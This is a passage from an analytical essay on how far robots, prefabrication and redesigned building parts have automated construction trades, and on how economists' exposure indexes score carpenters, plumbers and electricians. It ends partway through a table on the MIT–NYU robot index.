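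Shimizu's system, called SMART, had a similar problem with overheads. Maeda and Miyatake's *Improvement of a Computer Integrated and Automated Construction System for High-rise Building* describes its use on a 30-storey tower in Yokohama, where the time per floor fell from 7 days to 5.5 as the equipment and the workers improved. But the factory weighed 1,650 tons, and a crew had to assemble it before the first floor and dismantle it after the last. After allowing for the larger building, Shimizu had halved the labour for assembling, adjusting and maintaining the equipment since its first project, but it had not yet calculated whether the whole tower took less labour.

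The contractor Kajima calculated that its version would pay for itself after about eight buildings, which Potter estimates would take at least 20 years. Potter found no sign that anyone was still using these factories by 2021. They were never practical for low buildings, because setting one up typically took a month and could take three.

Shimizu returned to single-task robots in 2018 with machines that welded, lifted boards and fixed ceilings. According to Claims Journal (2018), they cut the number of workers needed for a task to a third or a quarter. But they could do only 1 per cent of construction work, and a Shimizu executive thought even 10 per cent might cost too much to reach. Cutting labour to a quarter on 1 per cent of the work saves 0.75 per cent of total labour, and doing so on 10 per cent would save 7.5 per cent. Obayashi used robots to pour and place the concrete for a dam,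 and expected productivity to rise by only about 10 per cent once all the automation was in place (Robotics & Automation News, 2020).

### Today's single-task machines

The newer machines do less than the Japanese robots attempted, and many of them get their instructions from a digital model of the building. TyBot doesn't need one, because it uses its own cameras to find where the reinforcing bars cross. The figures below come from the makers, except the painting figure, which comes from a contractor.

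| Operation | Example | Output | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Dusty Robotics' FieldPrinter prints the positions of walls and pipes on the floor | Several times as fast as a crew with tape measures and chalk lines | Preparing the model, clearing the floor, setting up the surveying instrument |
| Ceiling drilling | Hilti's Jaibot drills the holes within its reach | No general figure | Driving it to each position, fitting anchors, hanging pipes and ducts |
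| Drywall finishing | Canvas's machine sprays and sands the joint compound | Two days instead of about a week | Hanging the boards, finishing edges and awkward spots |
| Rebar tying | TyBot ties reinforcing bars on bridge decks | More than 1,000 ties an hour | Placing the bars and tying enough of them to hold the mat still |
| Painting | Wall-painting robots in Singapore | One worker with three robots does the work of six | Supervising |

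These outputs are hard to compare. Canvas's figure is in calendar days, and much of the saving comes from shorter drying times, when nobody is working. TyBot's figure covers only tying, although ironworkers also spend much of their time carrying and placing the bars.

The painting figure is more useful because it is based on the number of workers. It comes from an interview with Edmund Ng, the founder of a Singapore painting firm, in *Turning to robots amid S'pore's construction labour crunch* (Ng, 2026). The firm started using robots in 2025, and Edmund Ng compared how many workers were assigned to the job before and after. The sixfold gain is much larger than most of the Japanese robots achieved, though it applies to large plain walls and not to all of a painter's job.

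Panel installation has advanced less. Ng describes a robot for installing lightweight concrete wall panels at a Singapore rail depot in May 2026, but gives no figures for its output. The robot derives from Shimizu's ceiling robot and has a similar benefit, since panels are heavy and awkward to hold in place.

Takenaka chose even simpler machines. Skilled workers from more than 50 occupations pass through one of its sites, so a robot for a single trade's main task helps few of them. Miyaguchi's team chose chores that many trades share, such as moving materials and sweeping. One robot cart carries up to 600 kilograms and follows a person, so nobody has to program a route through a site that changes every day. Rental companies have added it to their fleets.

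Miyaguchi reports that fireproofing workers covered 125 square metres a day with a sweeping robot, up from 80 without it. Sweeping had taken up a fifth to a quarter of their day, so eliminating it would raise output to about 107 square metres at most. Something else must explain the rest of the increase, perhaps a different crew or an easier building.

### One brick wall

Bricklaying looks ideal for a robot because it repeats the same movement thousands of times. SAM, a machine from the New York company Construction Robotics, picks up a brick, spreads mortar on it and sets it in the wall. When SAM was new in 2015, the company put its output at 800 to 1,200 bricks a day, compared with about 500 for a human mason. The figure in later publicity was 3,000.

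People erect the platform that SAM runs along, load bricks and mortar, scrape off excess mortar and finish the joints. Masons also lay the corners and the bricks around awkward openings.

How much labour SAM saves depends on how long all this takes. Suppose a wall has 12,000 bricks. Masons working by hand would need 24 days of labour, and one labourer for every two masons would add another 12. Suppose also that masons spend a third of their time on joints, corners and openings, that the robot can lay 90 per cent of the bricks under one operator, and that two people need two days to set it up.

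| Days of labour | By hand | Robot at 1,200 bricks a day | Robot at 3,000 bricks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying bricks and mortar | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Laying the open wall | 16 | 9 | 3.6 |
| Joints, corners and openings | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Setting up the robot | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 36 | 33 | 27.6 |

The slower robot saves 8 per cent of the labour and the faster one 23 per cent. A robot that laid bricks instantly would save only a third, because 24 of the 36 days would remain. But masons would work for 8 days instead of 24, so the number of bricks laid per mason would triple. Construction Robotics advertised a three- to fivefold gain in masons' productivity, which could be true even on a job where the contractor's total labour fell by less than a tenth.

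The Australian company FBR avoided some of these problems by changing the materials. Its Hadrian X is a truck with a long boom that lays large concrete blocks and glues them together, so there are no mortar joints to finish. In 2018 it put up the block walls of a three-bedroom test house in under three days, and FBR later took a newer version to Florida to build demonstration houses. People still have to prepare the slab, supply pallets of blocks and build everything except the block walls. The truck also needs room to park beside the house, which rules out most extensions and repairs.

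Construction Robotics also sells a lifting arm that carries the weight of a block while a mason guides it into place. The mason still does the skilled work, much as a worker still had to drive the screws when using Shimizu's ceiling robot.

### Excavators without operators

Most of the new money is going into earthmoving. Bedrock Robotics, based in San Francisco, equips existing excavators to dig with nobody in the cab. In August 2026 the company announced that these machines were working on infrastructure projects for the contractors Sundt and Zachry (Obando, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*). Two months later it raised $600 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion (Thibault, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics digs up $600M in new funding*). Gravis Robotics, a Swiss company that makes self-driving software for several brands of excavator, raised $200 million in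 a round led by SoftBank (Stanciuc, 2026, *Gravis Robotics has raised a $200M Series A led by SoftBank*).

These sums reflect what investors expect and don't measure how much earth the machines move per hour or how often a person has to step in. If Bedrock's excavators are digging for paying contractors without an operator, they have passed the second threshold, paid work. Nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether they have passed the third, cost.

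Digging is easier to automate than most site work. An excavator already has the strength and the tool, so engineers only have to replace the person at the controls. The digital plan specifies the finished shape, hitting soil a little too hard does no harm unless there are buried pipes, and a second pass can correct a shallow cut. Automating excavators would affect machine operators, but it would be little evidence that robots could soon do the work of electricians or plumbers, who use hand tools and materials that are easier to damage.

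### Humanoids on trial

Shimizu began field trials of humanoid robots in 2026. One patrols the site of what will be Japan's tallest building, according to Quirke (2026) in *Japan’s Shimizu tests humanoid AI robots on site*. It walks at one metre per second along a route people chose in advance and inspects the site with a camera, but it does not handle building materials.

The project's separate robot arm is more interesting for the trades than its humanoid, which for now carries a camera up to places that a wheeled robot can't reach. Shimizu wants the arm to learn painting from human workers. If it works, it would bring the learning methods behind laundry-folding robots to a trade. Southeast Asia Construction's *Japanese contractor Shimizu carries out full-scale field trials of AI robots* (2026) describes the work on both robots as field trials aimed at practical use.

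### How many contractors use robots

The most often quoted adoption figures come from BuiltWorlds, a membership and research network for the construction industry. They seem to show that robot use fell by a third and then nearly tripled.

| Report | Year described | Contractors using robots | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | 2024 | 65% | "Robotics or automated machinery" |
| 2025 | 2025 | 46% | "Robotics or automated machinery" |
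| 2026 | 2025 | 29%, including 12% with pilots only | "Jobsite robotics" |
| 2026 | 2026 | 79%, including 32% with pilots only | "Jobsite robotics" |

The two figures for 2025 probably differ because the definition changed. BuiltWorlds' *Sentiment Around Construction Robotics Innovation Rises While Implementation Wavers* (2025) gives the first pair and uses the broad wording. In 2024, BuiltWorlds' categories included autonomous heavy equipment and robots in prefabrication plants (Building Design+Construction, 2024). The BuiltWorlds (2026) questionnaire has separate sections for jobsite robots and autonomous machinery, so a contractor with only a self-driving bulldozer would have counted under the old definition but not the new one. Joining the two pairs into one series would therefore be a mistake.

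The fall from 65 to 46 per cent may not have been a move away from robots either. Audrey Lynch, who wrote the reports, attributed it to fewer pilot projects and noted more repeated use.

The jump from 29 to 79 per cent, which BuiltWorlds announced as a doubling of adoption, is harder to accept because it doesn't match two other BuiltWorlds summaries. In the more detailed one, *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026), 19 per cent of respondents use robots selectively, 16 per cent use them regularly and 32 per cent have pilots, a total of 67 per cent. The other, *2026 Annual Equipment & Robotics Benchmarking Report* (2026), gives the rise in use as "nearly 45%", but the jump is 50 percentage points, or about 170 per cent.

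None of the summaries gives a sample size, but it was probably tiny. The detailed one contains nine different percentages, and each matches a whole number of firms out of 31. For example, 14 firms out of 31 rounds to 45 per cent, 11 to 35 per cent and 6 to 19 per cent. Such a match would be very unlikely if hundreds of firms had answered. A sample of 62 would fit as well, and would also allow the 79 per cent, which is impossible with 31.

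If 11 of 31 firms had gone beyond pilots, the true share could be anywhere from about 20 to 55 per cent, even with a random sample. This sample was not random, and firms that join a technology network and complete a 15-minute robotics questionnaire are likely to be keener on robots than a typical contractor. A different mix of firms may also answer each year. The series therefore can't show whether adoption is rising or how fast.

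The survey is useful for describing how firms keen on robots use them. No respondent called robots a standard part of operations. Layout was the most common use, at 45 per cent, followed by scanning finished work at 35 per cent, and every other use was at 6 per cent or below. About 3 per cent regularly used autonomous machinery, according to BuiltWorlds' summary of its 2026 results on autonomous machinery. The differences between the leading uses and the rest are large enough to be meaningful even in a small sample. Users also named accuracy as a benefit more often than saving manual effort, so a rise in adoption would not imply an equal fall in labour.

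Singapore has a better count because it also covers projects without robots. Ng, citing the government's Building and Construction Authority, reports that more than 25 types of robot are in use on about 60 projects, or about 5 per cent of larger projects, compared with virtually none in 2022. Public agencies have driven much of the growth. The public agency JTC has required robots in its construction tenders since late 2025, and 16 of the 31 public housing projects tendered since 2025 will use them.

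Even this count depends on which machines and sites are included. Singapore's transport authority used robotic machines to spray concrete in the tunnels of a metro line that opened in 2017, so "virtually none" in 2022 must refer to a narrower class of machine or site. A project where a robot paints every wall also counts the same as one that uses a robot for a single afternoon.

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, recorded sales of almost 200,000 professional service robots worldwide in 2024, more than half of them for transport and logistics. The federation treats construction as a separate category, so the total doesn't measure how many robots are on building sites. Sales figures also don't indicate whether contractors still use a machine a year after buying it.

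### What robots did first, and why

Layout is a good first job for a robot. The digital model supplies every position, the floor is flat, and the robot only prints lines in ink, which can be wiped off if they are in the wrong place. Scanning is even safer because it changes nothing in the building. Both are forms of measuring, which fits the expectation from Moravec's paradox that machines would take over the thinking in a trade before the handwork.

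Among physical tasks, contractors have had the most success automating work on large, repeated surfaces. Yoshida, in *Automation and Robotics in Construction*, lists the machines that Japanese companies announced between 1982 and 1991, including separate robots for placing, levelling and finishing concrete floors. Painting, drywall finishing and fireproofing share the advantage that one set-up allows hours of nearly identical work. Thibault (2026), in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*, likewise observes that small machines for repetitive tasks have done best for years.

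Drilling and rebar tying involve forceful but simple contact. A drill stops at a set depth, and a tie can be slightly crooked without weakening the slab. Fitting the pipe that hangs from the drilled hole varies much more, and people still do it.

Most of these robots also need some kind of digital building model, which large parts of the industry don't use, Tyler Sewall of BuiltWorlds told Building Design+Construction. Sewall added that contractors worry about who is responsible if a robot marks the layout wrongly. A big contractor can spread the cost of making a model and settling responsibility for errors over hundreds of rooms, but a carpenter fixing one crooked door frame cannot.

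### Repairs in occupied buildings

Almost none of this deployment involves repair. BuiltWorlds asks about jobsites, Singapore counts construction projects, and the Japanese contractors were building towers. Yoshida's list includes some machines for existing buildings, such as window cleaners, duct cleaners and robots that inspect wall tiles, but they only clean or look for faults, and a person still has to fix what they find. One exception was a robot that chipped away damaged concrete in tunnels, which have no residents and miles of continuous wall.

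The presence of people is itself an obstacle to using robots. When Shimizu introduced its robots in 2018, it planned to run them only on night shifts, when no workers would be around, because of safety and regulatory concerns, according to The Star (2018). This approach would not work for plumbing repairs in homes, because families can't be expected to leave the house every time a tap needs mending.

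The closest thing to an exception is a small tracked machine from the British company Q-Bot, which sprays insulation onto the underside of wooden ground floors in existing houses. It gets in through an opening and works below the floorboards, where the gap is too cramped for most people to work in comfortably. An operator outside steers it by remote control, and it doesn't have to find a fault, take anything apart or deal with the residents.

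## Changing the building instead of the robot

Builders can reduce skilled work on site without a robot as dexterous as a carpenter. They can redesign parts so that fitting them takes less skill, or have a factory make larger pieces for a site crew to join. Both methods are about a century old or more, and they have changed the trades far more than construction robots have.

### Five redesigned jobs

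Plasterboard, which Americans call drywall, is the clearest case. Before plasterboard, workers nailed thin wooden strips called lath across the frame, and plasterers spread wet plaster over them. According to Hackaday's *A Brief History of Drywall* (2022), the work took considerable skill, the plaster took a long time to dry, and cool weather often made the job impossible. Plasterboard arrives flat and dry. *Dry and Ready in Half the Time* (2022), a history of the material, ranks it among the twentieth century's most disruptive technologies for building workers, because it threatened the livelihoods of tens of thousands of tradespeople.

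| Change | Work that moved to a factory | Work that disappeared | Work still done on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasterboard | Mixing and flattening most of the plaster | Nailing lath, most of the drying time | Hanging boards, finishing joints |
| Roof trusses | Cutting the timbers and joining them into triangular frames | Measuring and cutting each rafter by hand | Lifting, spacing and bracing the trusses |
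| Pre-hung doors | Cutting hinge recesses, hanging the door in its frame | Trimming the door to fit | Setting the frame upright and fixing it |
| Flexible pipe with push-fit joints | Building a seal and grip into each fitting | Soldering, many joints at corners | Choosing the route, cutting pipe, testing for leaks |
| Power nailers | Joining nails into strips | Most of the hammering | Positioning the timber, choosing where to nail |

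Moving work affects employment differently from eliminating it. Home Innovation Research Labs (2018), an American housing research company, observes that pre-hung doors, windows and cabinets either move the craftsman from the site to a workshop or replace the craftsman with machinery. Door-making moved early, and by 1977 doors made up close to two-fifths of the output of US factories that made wooden fittings, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1982).

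Changes in piping eliminated more of the work instead of moving it elsewhere. Potter (2025) notes in *Labor Productivity in Construction* that plumbers' unions have lobbied against rules allowing flexible plastic pipe in place of copper, because it is easier for non-plumbers to install. Push-fit joints should also be easier for robots than screwed joints, because pushing a pipe straight into a socket avoids crossed threads.

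### What happened to the carpenters' hours

Roof trusses and wall panels have the best figures. In the mid-1990s, two trade bodies, the Wood Truss Council of America and the Building Systems Council, compared two identical 2,600-square-foot houses. Carpenters framed one from loose timber, and a crew assembled the other from factory-made parts. *Framing the American Dream* gives the results:

| | Loose timber | Factory-made parts |
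|---|---|---|
| Labour on site | 401 hours | 148 hours |
| Cost of that labour, with crane | $8,020 | $3,460 |
| Timber or parts | $12,928 | $14,457 |
| Scrap removal | $425 | $100 |
| Total | $21,373 | $18,017 |

Work on site fell by 253 hours, but some of that work must have moved to the factory. The factory-made parts contained about $2,400 less timber but cost $1,529 more, so the factory added about $3,900 for labour, metal connectors, machinery and profit. If half of that paid for labour at the site's rate of $20 an hour, about 100 hours moved to the factory and about 150 disappeared. If the factory paid less per hour, more hours moved.

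The sponsors had an interest in the result, although a repeat in 2015 had a similar result, 373.5 hours against 152.1, according to the trade publication SBC Industry. Pro Builder's *Component Framing Wins Hands Down in Side-by-Side Test* also reports that the house built from loose timber needed skilled carpenters, while less-skilled workers could tip or crane the factory parts into place.

A large saving on this one job is a much smaller share of the labour for a whole house. Potter puts current US housebuilding at about 86.5 hours of labour per 100 square feet, or some 2,250 hours for a house of this size, so the 253 hours saved are 11 per cent of the total.

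Even that saving doesn't show up in the national figures. Building 100 square feet took 85 hours in 1962 and 82 in 1969. Since then, trusses have spread to roughly two-thirds of new US houses, according to Green Building Advisor's *About Roof Trusses*. The current figure is slightly higher than the older ones, but it comes from builders' estimating guides and they come from a government study, so the small rise means little. A large fall would still be hard to miss. Houses now have more bathrooms, better energy efficiency and more metal ties against wind and earthquakes, and these improvements seem to have taken up much of the labour that better parts saved.

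### From drawings to a wall

Prefabrication ranges from cut timbers through flat panels to whole rooms, called modules. A typical wall panel goes through these steps:

1. Software converts the architect's drawings into a list of parts and cuts.
2. A saw cuts each timber to length. In a system from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, which the World Economic Forum (2018) describes, a robot holds the beam and guides it during sawing.
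3. Workers or robots lay the timbers on a flat table and fasten them together.
4. At later stations, workers may add boards, insulation, windows, pipes and wiring.
5. A truck delivers the panels, and a crane lifts them into place. The site crew joins them, seals the gaps and connects the services.

A factory gives a robot the conditions it lacks on a building site. The timber arrives in a known place, the floor is level and the light is constant. If a panel comes out wrong, workers can take it apart before it becomes part of a house. The factory also makes both the door and its opening, so the door doesn't have to fit a frame that has settled for a century.

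### Where factory-built homes caught on

| Place | Share | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | About 85% | Factory-built single-family homes |
| Scotland | 70–75% | New housing, mostly timber panels and modules |
| England and Wales | 20–30% | New housing using off-site construction |
| Japan | About 15% | Detached homes with prefabricated elements |
| United States | 3% | Housing from modular or other factory-built systems |

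The Swedish figure comes from Potter's *Should US homebuilders emulate Sweden?* and the Japanese one from an older comparison by Architizer, an architecture site. Wood Central (2026) gives the American figure. The British figures come from *HUD's Past, Present, and Future Role in Accelerating U.S. Offsite Construction*, a study by Rupnik, Smith and Schmetterer for the US housing department.

The figures depend as much on the definition used as on the country. Architizer puts the whole UK at 5 per cent, far below either British figure in the table. The US share is tiny even though most new American houses have factory-made roofs. A forecaster who looked only at sales of factory-built homes would miss much of the carpentry that has already moved from American building sites to factories.

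Sweden and Japan gave factories steady demand and consistent rules. Between 1965 and 1974 a Swedish government programme built a million homes, about half of them using off-site construction. Japan certifies entire housing systems, which simplifies local permits and inspections and has given buyers better access to mortgages. The United States, by contrast, has about 20,000 permitting jurisdictions. In Green Building Advisor's *An Architect's Take on Sweden's Factory-Built Houses*, the architect Gregory La Vardera writes that Sweden's short outdoor building season also favoured factories, and that American walls are so cheap and simple that building them in a factory saves little.

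It is less clear that factories save much labour. Rupnik and colleagues, who favour off-site construction, cite research that found labour productivity was about 10 per cent higher among Sweden's industrialised housebuilders than in construction overall, which means about 9 per cent less labour for the same output. Potter sees little evidence that prefabrication has raised productivity or cut costs for Swedish single-family homes, but somewhat better evidence for apartments. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because transport and factory overheads could easily cancel out a 9 per cent labour saving.

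Lower costs can also come from lower wages. Wolf Street's *Modular Construction* (2021) compares factory carpenters in Boise, Idaho, earning $18 an hour with carpenters in the San Francisco Bay Area earning $50. At those rates, a factory could use more than twice as many hours of labour as a Bay Area building site and still spend less on wages. The Bay Area would then lose carpentry jobs even though the work had become less efficient.

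### Katerra and the cost of an idle factory

Katerra, a Californian start-up, made the best-funded attempt to industrialise American building. Its chief executive, Michael Marks, explained in McKinsey's *Voices on Infrastructure* that it planned to make walls and floors with the plumbing, wiring and ventilation already inside. Its workforce peaked at about 8,500. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2021, having spent more than $2 billion in just over six years, according to Architect Magazine's *Katerra’s $2 Billion Legacy*.

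Katerra partly blamed the pandemic, and a lender backed by its investor SoftBank became insolvent that March. Observers told Construction Dive that Katerra's biggest unsolved problem was persuading developers to leave their usual subcontractors. Tom Hardiman of the Modular Building Institute, a trade association, thought the company had expanded too fast across states with different rules for off-site building (Pro Builder's *Katerra Received $2 Billion in Funding*).

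We can't tell from one bankruptcy which cause mattered most, but British companies with neither Katerra's reach nor its lender also ran into trouble. Two leading makers of modular homes, L&G and Ilke, closed in 2023, although Ilke had received £60 million from a government agency. A House of Lords inquiry found a stronger case for modules in taller buildings than in ordinary two- and three-storey houses (Morby, *Government wasted millions on failed MMC housing push*, 2024). It also found that insurers and warranty providers were wary of the new methods (Specification Online, *MMC sector may continue to struggle without a fresh approach from the Government*, 2024).

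Factories also have fixed costs that a conventional builder avoids. Suppose a plant costs $12 million a year in rent, machinery and permanent staff. That adds $20,000 to each home if the plant makes 600 a year, but $60,000 if a housing slump cuts output to 200. A builder who hires subcontractors for each job can hire fewer in a slump. Steady orders are therefore especially valuable to a factory. The Scottish contractor CCG set up a panel factory after winning a public contract that promised three housing developments in a row.

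A factory can't easily make up for weak local demand by selling further away. Potter puts the usual limit for shipping large building parts at about a day's drive. Parts also need extra structure to survive the journey and extra connectors at the building site. The whole US market is only about a million single-family homes a year, compared with 15 million cars, and it is split among many small factories.

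### Robots in shipping containers

Some newer companies bring the factory to or near the building site. The British start-up AUAR packs a robot arm, cameras and a saw into one shipping container. The arm selects and cuts timber and assembles it into panels for walls, floors and ceilings, either in a tent on site or in a nearby building. In its first North American venture, AUAR shipped two units to the United States, according to Global Construction Review's *UK start-up ships two robotic housebuilding ‘micro-factories’ to the US*.

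Wood Central's *The Robot That Frames a House in a Day* (2026) reports the company's claim that a unit can produce the whole timber frame of a house in 24 hours. Pro Builder's *These AI Robots Can Help Build Homes* gives its capacity as up to 180 homes a year, or about one every two days. Neither figure measures what customers have built with the machine.

A container should reduce two of Katerra's problems, because it costs far less than a large plant and can move to where the orders are. Automating the factory work would save little labour, though. In the American framing test, factory-made parts had already removed most of the site hours without a robot. A robot that did all the factory work would save perhaps another 100 hours, or less than 5 per cent of the labour in the house. People would still have to put up the panels and do the plumbing, wiring and finishing. A similar mobile factory,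 which uses technology from the robotics company Tharsus, also leaves the assembly of each home to skilled and unskilled workers, according to Green Building Advisor's *Automated Home Building with Mobile Factories*.

### Replacing parts instead of mending them

These changes do little for existing buildings. Renovation accounts for nearly half of US spending on residential construction, about twice its share in 1970. The country has well over 80 million single-family homes and builds a million new ones a year, so designs that are easier to build and repair will take generations to spread through the housing stock.

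Repairing old materials also still requires the skills that go with them. Under repair instructions for damaged plaster from GSA, the US government's property agency, workers look for water stains, flaking and powdery patches, then pull the loose material off by hand. Plasterboard can fill the hole, but someone still has to judge which of the surrounding plaster is sound.

Equipment inside a building is easier to change than the building itself. Suppose mending a pump takes three hours at $100 an hour and a $50 part, so the repair costs $350. Fitting a new $200 pump in 45 minutes costs $275. The customer saves $75, and the job takes three-quarters less labour. As factories make goods cheaper and labour stays expensive, replacement becomes cheaper than repair in more cases.

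Household appliances have gone furthest in this direction, since owners often replace the whole machine. In heating systems, technicians usually replace one part at a time. Many modern boilers and furnaces display a fault code, and the technician changes a fan, a sensor or a circuit board instead of mending it. Cars are too expensive to throw away, but sensors now do part of the diagnosis. New cars sold in the United States have had a standard diagnostic socket since the 1996 model year. A code often only narrows the search. For example, a warning of too much air in the fuel mixture could mean a leaking hose, a faulty sensor or a weak pump.

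Pipes and wires inside walls have changed least. A sensor can detect a leak and shut off the water, but a plumber still has to open the wall and reach the pipe. Buildings can be designed to make this easier. In Japan, companies take apart some older prefabricated houses, refurbish whole modules and reuse them in new developments. The national housing finance agency keeps technical records that help them do this, but most old houses have no such records.

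### One trade, two forecasts

Prefabrication reduces carpentry work more when new building makes up a larger share of the trade. Suppose a country's carpenters spend half their hours on new buildings and half on existing ones. If factory-made parts cut the hours on new buildings by 40 per cent and nothing else changes, total carpentry hours fall by 20 per cent. Work on existing buildings then makes up 62.5 per cent of the remaining hours.

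Employment statistics could exaggerate the loss of carpentry work. A carpenter who moves from a building site to a truss factory may be counted as a factory assembler, so the number of carpenters falls by one even though that person still nails roof timbers together.

The change would also make the remaining carpenters harder to replace. Factories take the repetitive work first, which suits robots best. Those carpenters would then spend more of their time on leaning frames and hidden damage, so a robot that could have done half of a carpenter's work before the change might do much less than half afterwards.

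## From automated tasks to automated jobs: the exposure studies

Economists usually estimate how much of an occupation machines could take over by computing an exposure index, which scores how far the occupation's tasks or abilities overlap with what a technology can do. The published indexes give the trades very different scores. A 2013 study put the chance that machines could do a carpenter's whole job at 72 per cent. Indexes of exposure to language models rank the trades near the bottom, while a 2026 index of exposure to robots ranks construction at the top. Much of the disagreement arises because the indexes measure different things.

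### How an index turns tasks into a score

Most indexes start from O*NET. Researchers rate each task or ability against the technology, weight the ratings by how much each one matters in the job, and average them.

The most widely used ratings for language models come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2023). A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a carpenter divides the week like this:

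| Task | Share of time | Rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing estimates | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
| Ordering timber through a supplier's stock system | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Cutting, fitting and fixing | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Index | | | 0.15 |

An unweighted average of the three ratings would be 0.50, so the weights matter as much as the ratings. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) estimate the time shares from O*NET's surveys of how often workers do each task. For its own index, the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude to estimate them.

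The 0.5, which isn't a measurement either, gives partial credit for software that may not exist yet. With no credit the carpenter would score 0.10, and with full credit 0.20. Mouchel and colleagues had seven AI models rate all 18,796 combinations of task and occupation in O*NET. At the usual 0.5, they found fewer exposed workers on their main index than on Eloundou's, but when they gave no credit for unbuilt software, they found more. They conclude that no data can settle which value is right.

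### Routine and non-routine work

The practice of dividing jobs into tasks goes back to a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. They called a task routine if a programmer could write down its rules, and Autor's later work on Polanyi's paradox relies on the same distinction. The three expected computers to take over routine tasks, to help people with analysis and negotiation, and to make little difference to manual work that needs constant adjustment, such as driving a truck. Most trade work also needs constant adjustment.

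In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane measured routine manual work using finger dexterity scores from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, O*NET's predecessor. A job that needed nimble fingers therefore counted as easier to automate. Ten years later, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University treated the same ability as an obstacle to automation.

Both choices make sense for some jobs. A dexterity score does not distinguish an assembler who fits the same part all day from an electrician who finds different wiring in every old junction box, because both need nimble fingers.

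### Frey and Osborne's probabilities

Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper is famous for putting 47 per cent of US employment at high risk of automation. It estimated whether computer-controlled machines could technically do the work, perhaps within a decade or two. OODA Loop's *No, AI Robots Won't Take All Our Jobs* makes a broader claim, describing these jobs as at risk of being eliminated.

They began by asking machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not, choosing ones where the answer seemed clear. They then took nine O*NET variables that stood for three engineering bottlenecks:

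- Perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and working in cramped spaces or awkward positions.
- Creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- Social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

Frey and Osborne fitted a statistical model relating the nine scores to the 70 labels, which gave similar probabilities to occupations with similar scores. They applied it to 702 occupations and classed those with a probability above 70 per cent as high risk.

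The table sets their results for the trades beside job counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Occupation | Probability of automation | Jobs in 2012 | Jobs in 2024 or 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenters | 72% | 901,200 | 889,700 | −1% |
| Heating, air conditioning and refrigeration mechanics | 65% | 267,600 | 425,200 | +59% |
| General maintenance and repair workers | 64% | 1,325,100 | 1,621,800 | +22% |
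| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 35% | 386,900 | 504,500 | +30% |
| Electricians | 15% | 583,500 | 821,000 | +41% |

Total employment in the five trades grew by 23 per cent. Part of that growth was recovery from a building slump that had bottomed out shortly before 2012. The Bureau has also revised its methods since then, so the small fall for carpenters means little. Heating mechanics had the second-highest probability and grew fastest, so the probabilities predicted even the trades' relative growth poorly.

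Rising employment does not refute a claim about what machines can technically do, but the gap between carpenters and electricians is also suspicious on technical grounds. Both do varied handwork in awkward places, and it is hard to see why machines would be almost five times as likely to be able to do one job as the other. Six of the nine variables have nothing to do with handling objects, and a model trained on only 70 examples can turn modest differences in such scores into large differences in probability.

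### Robot patents and language models

Michael Webb's 2019 index replaced expert opinion with patents. He looked for pairs of verbs and objects that appear both in robot patents and in O*NET's task descriptions. If inventors have patented many robots that weld pipe, an occupation whose tasks include welding pipe scores higher.

Matching patents to tasks avoids asking anyone to guess, but a patent's wording may leave out the conditions the invention needs to work. A patent for a machine that welds pipe on a factory turntable can match the task of a plumber welding pipe under a floor. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, add that the patents reflect the robots of past decades, which were mostly programmed for repetitive factory work.

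Indexes of exposure to language models put manual trades at the opposite end of the scale. Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks for carpenters' and plumbers' helpers. Anthropic's index, based on actual use of Claude, found zero coverage for 30 per cent of US workers, including motorcycle mechanics. Matthias Mertens and colleagues asked experienced workers to judge language models' output. Sartor and colleagues calculated from those results that the models could complete 12 per cent of tasks in construction and mining without human edits, compared with 52 per cent in computing and mathematics.

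The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) turned such measures into official labels, from low to very high. Nordqvist's *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (2026) explains that the Bureau drew on five outside measures, two of them based on records of people using AI systems. It also notes that plumbers rank near the bottom of several exposure lists.

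The trades get low exposure scores largely by definition. Mouchel and colleagues, for instance, told their AI raters to give 0 to any task dominated by physical work, and to judge each task by the step that takes the most time. If a language model finds the fault in a boiler in two minutes and a technician then spends an hour replacing the part, the whole repair can score 0. A low score therefore leaves out some of the help that AI gives tradespeople now, and it isn't evidence of what robots can or can't do, now or later.

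### The MIT and NYU robot index

Sartor and colleagues, at MIT and New York University, built an index for robots by linking what robots might do to the abilities that each occupation requires:

1. They used an AI model to reduce 78 documents on robotics to 16 capabilities, such as grasping, moving over terrain, sensing touch and reasoning about tasks.
2. Another AI model rated how closely each capability relates to each of O*NET's 52 abilities, from 0 to 4. It answered five times in each of four roles, such as robotics engineer and occupational therapist. Sartor and colleagues averaged the 20 ratings and divided by 4, which gives a number between 0 and 1.
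3. They added up the 16 numbers for each ability.
4. They averaged these sums over all the abilities in an occupation, giving more weight to the abilities it needs most.

If *X* is the number from the second step, for capability *c* and ability *a*, the formulas are:

*R*ₐ = sum of *X*꜀ₐ over the 16 capabilities

raw exposure = sum of (*R*ₐ × *w*ₐ) ÷ sum of *w*ₐ, where *w*ₐ = (importance ÷ 5) × (level ÷ 7)

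O*NET supplies both parts of the weight *w*. Importance runs from 1 to 5, and level, which is how much of the ability the job demands, runs from 0 to 7. An ability with an importance of 4 and a level of 3.5 has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

Manual dexterity, for example, has a score (*R*) of 7.00, because each of the four manipulation capabilities got the full 1.00 and the other 12 added about 3 in total. The next table uses the real *R* values for three abilities and invented weights for two simplified jobs.

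| Ability | *R* | Weight in a building job | Weight in a sales job |
|---|---|---|---|
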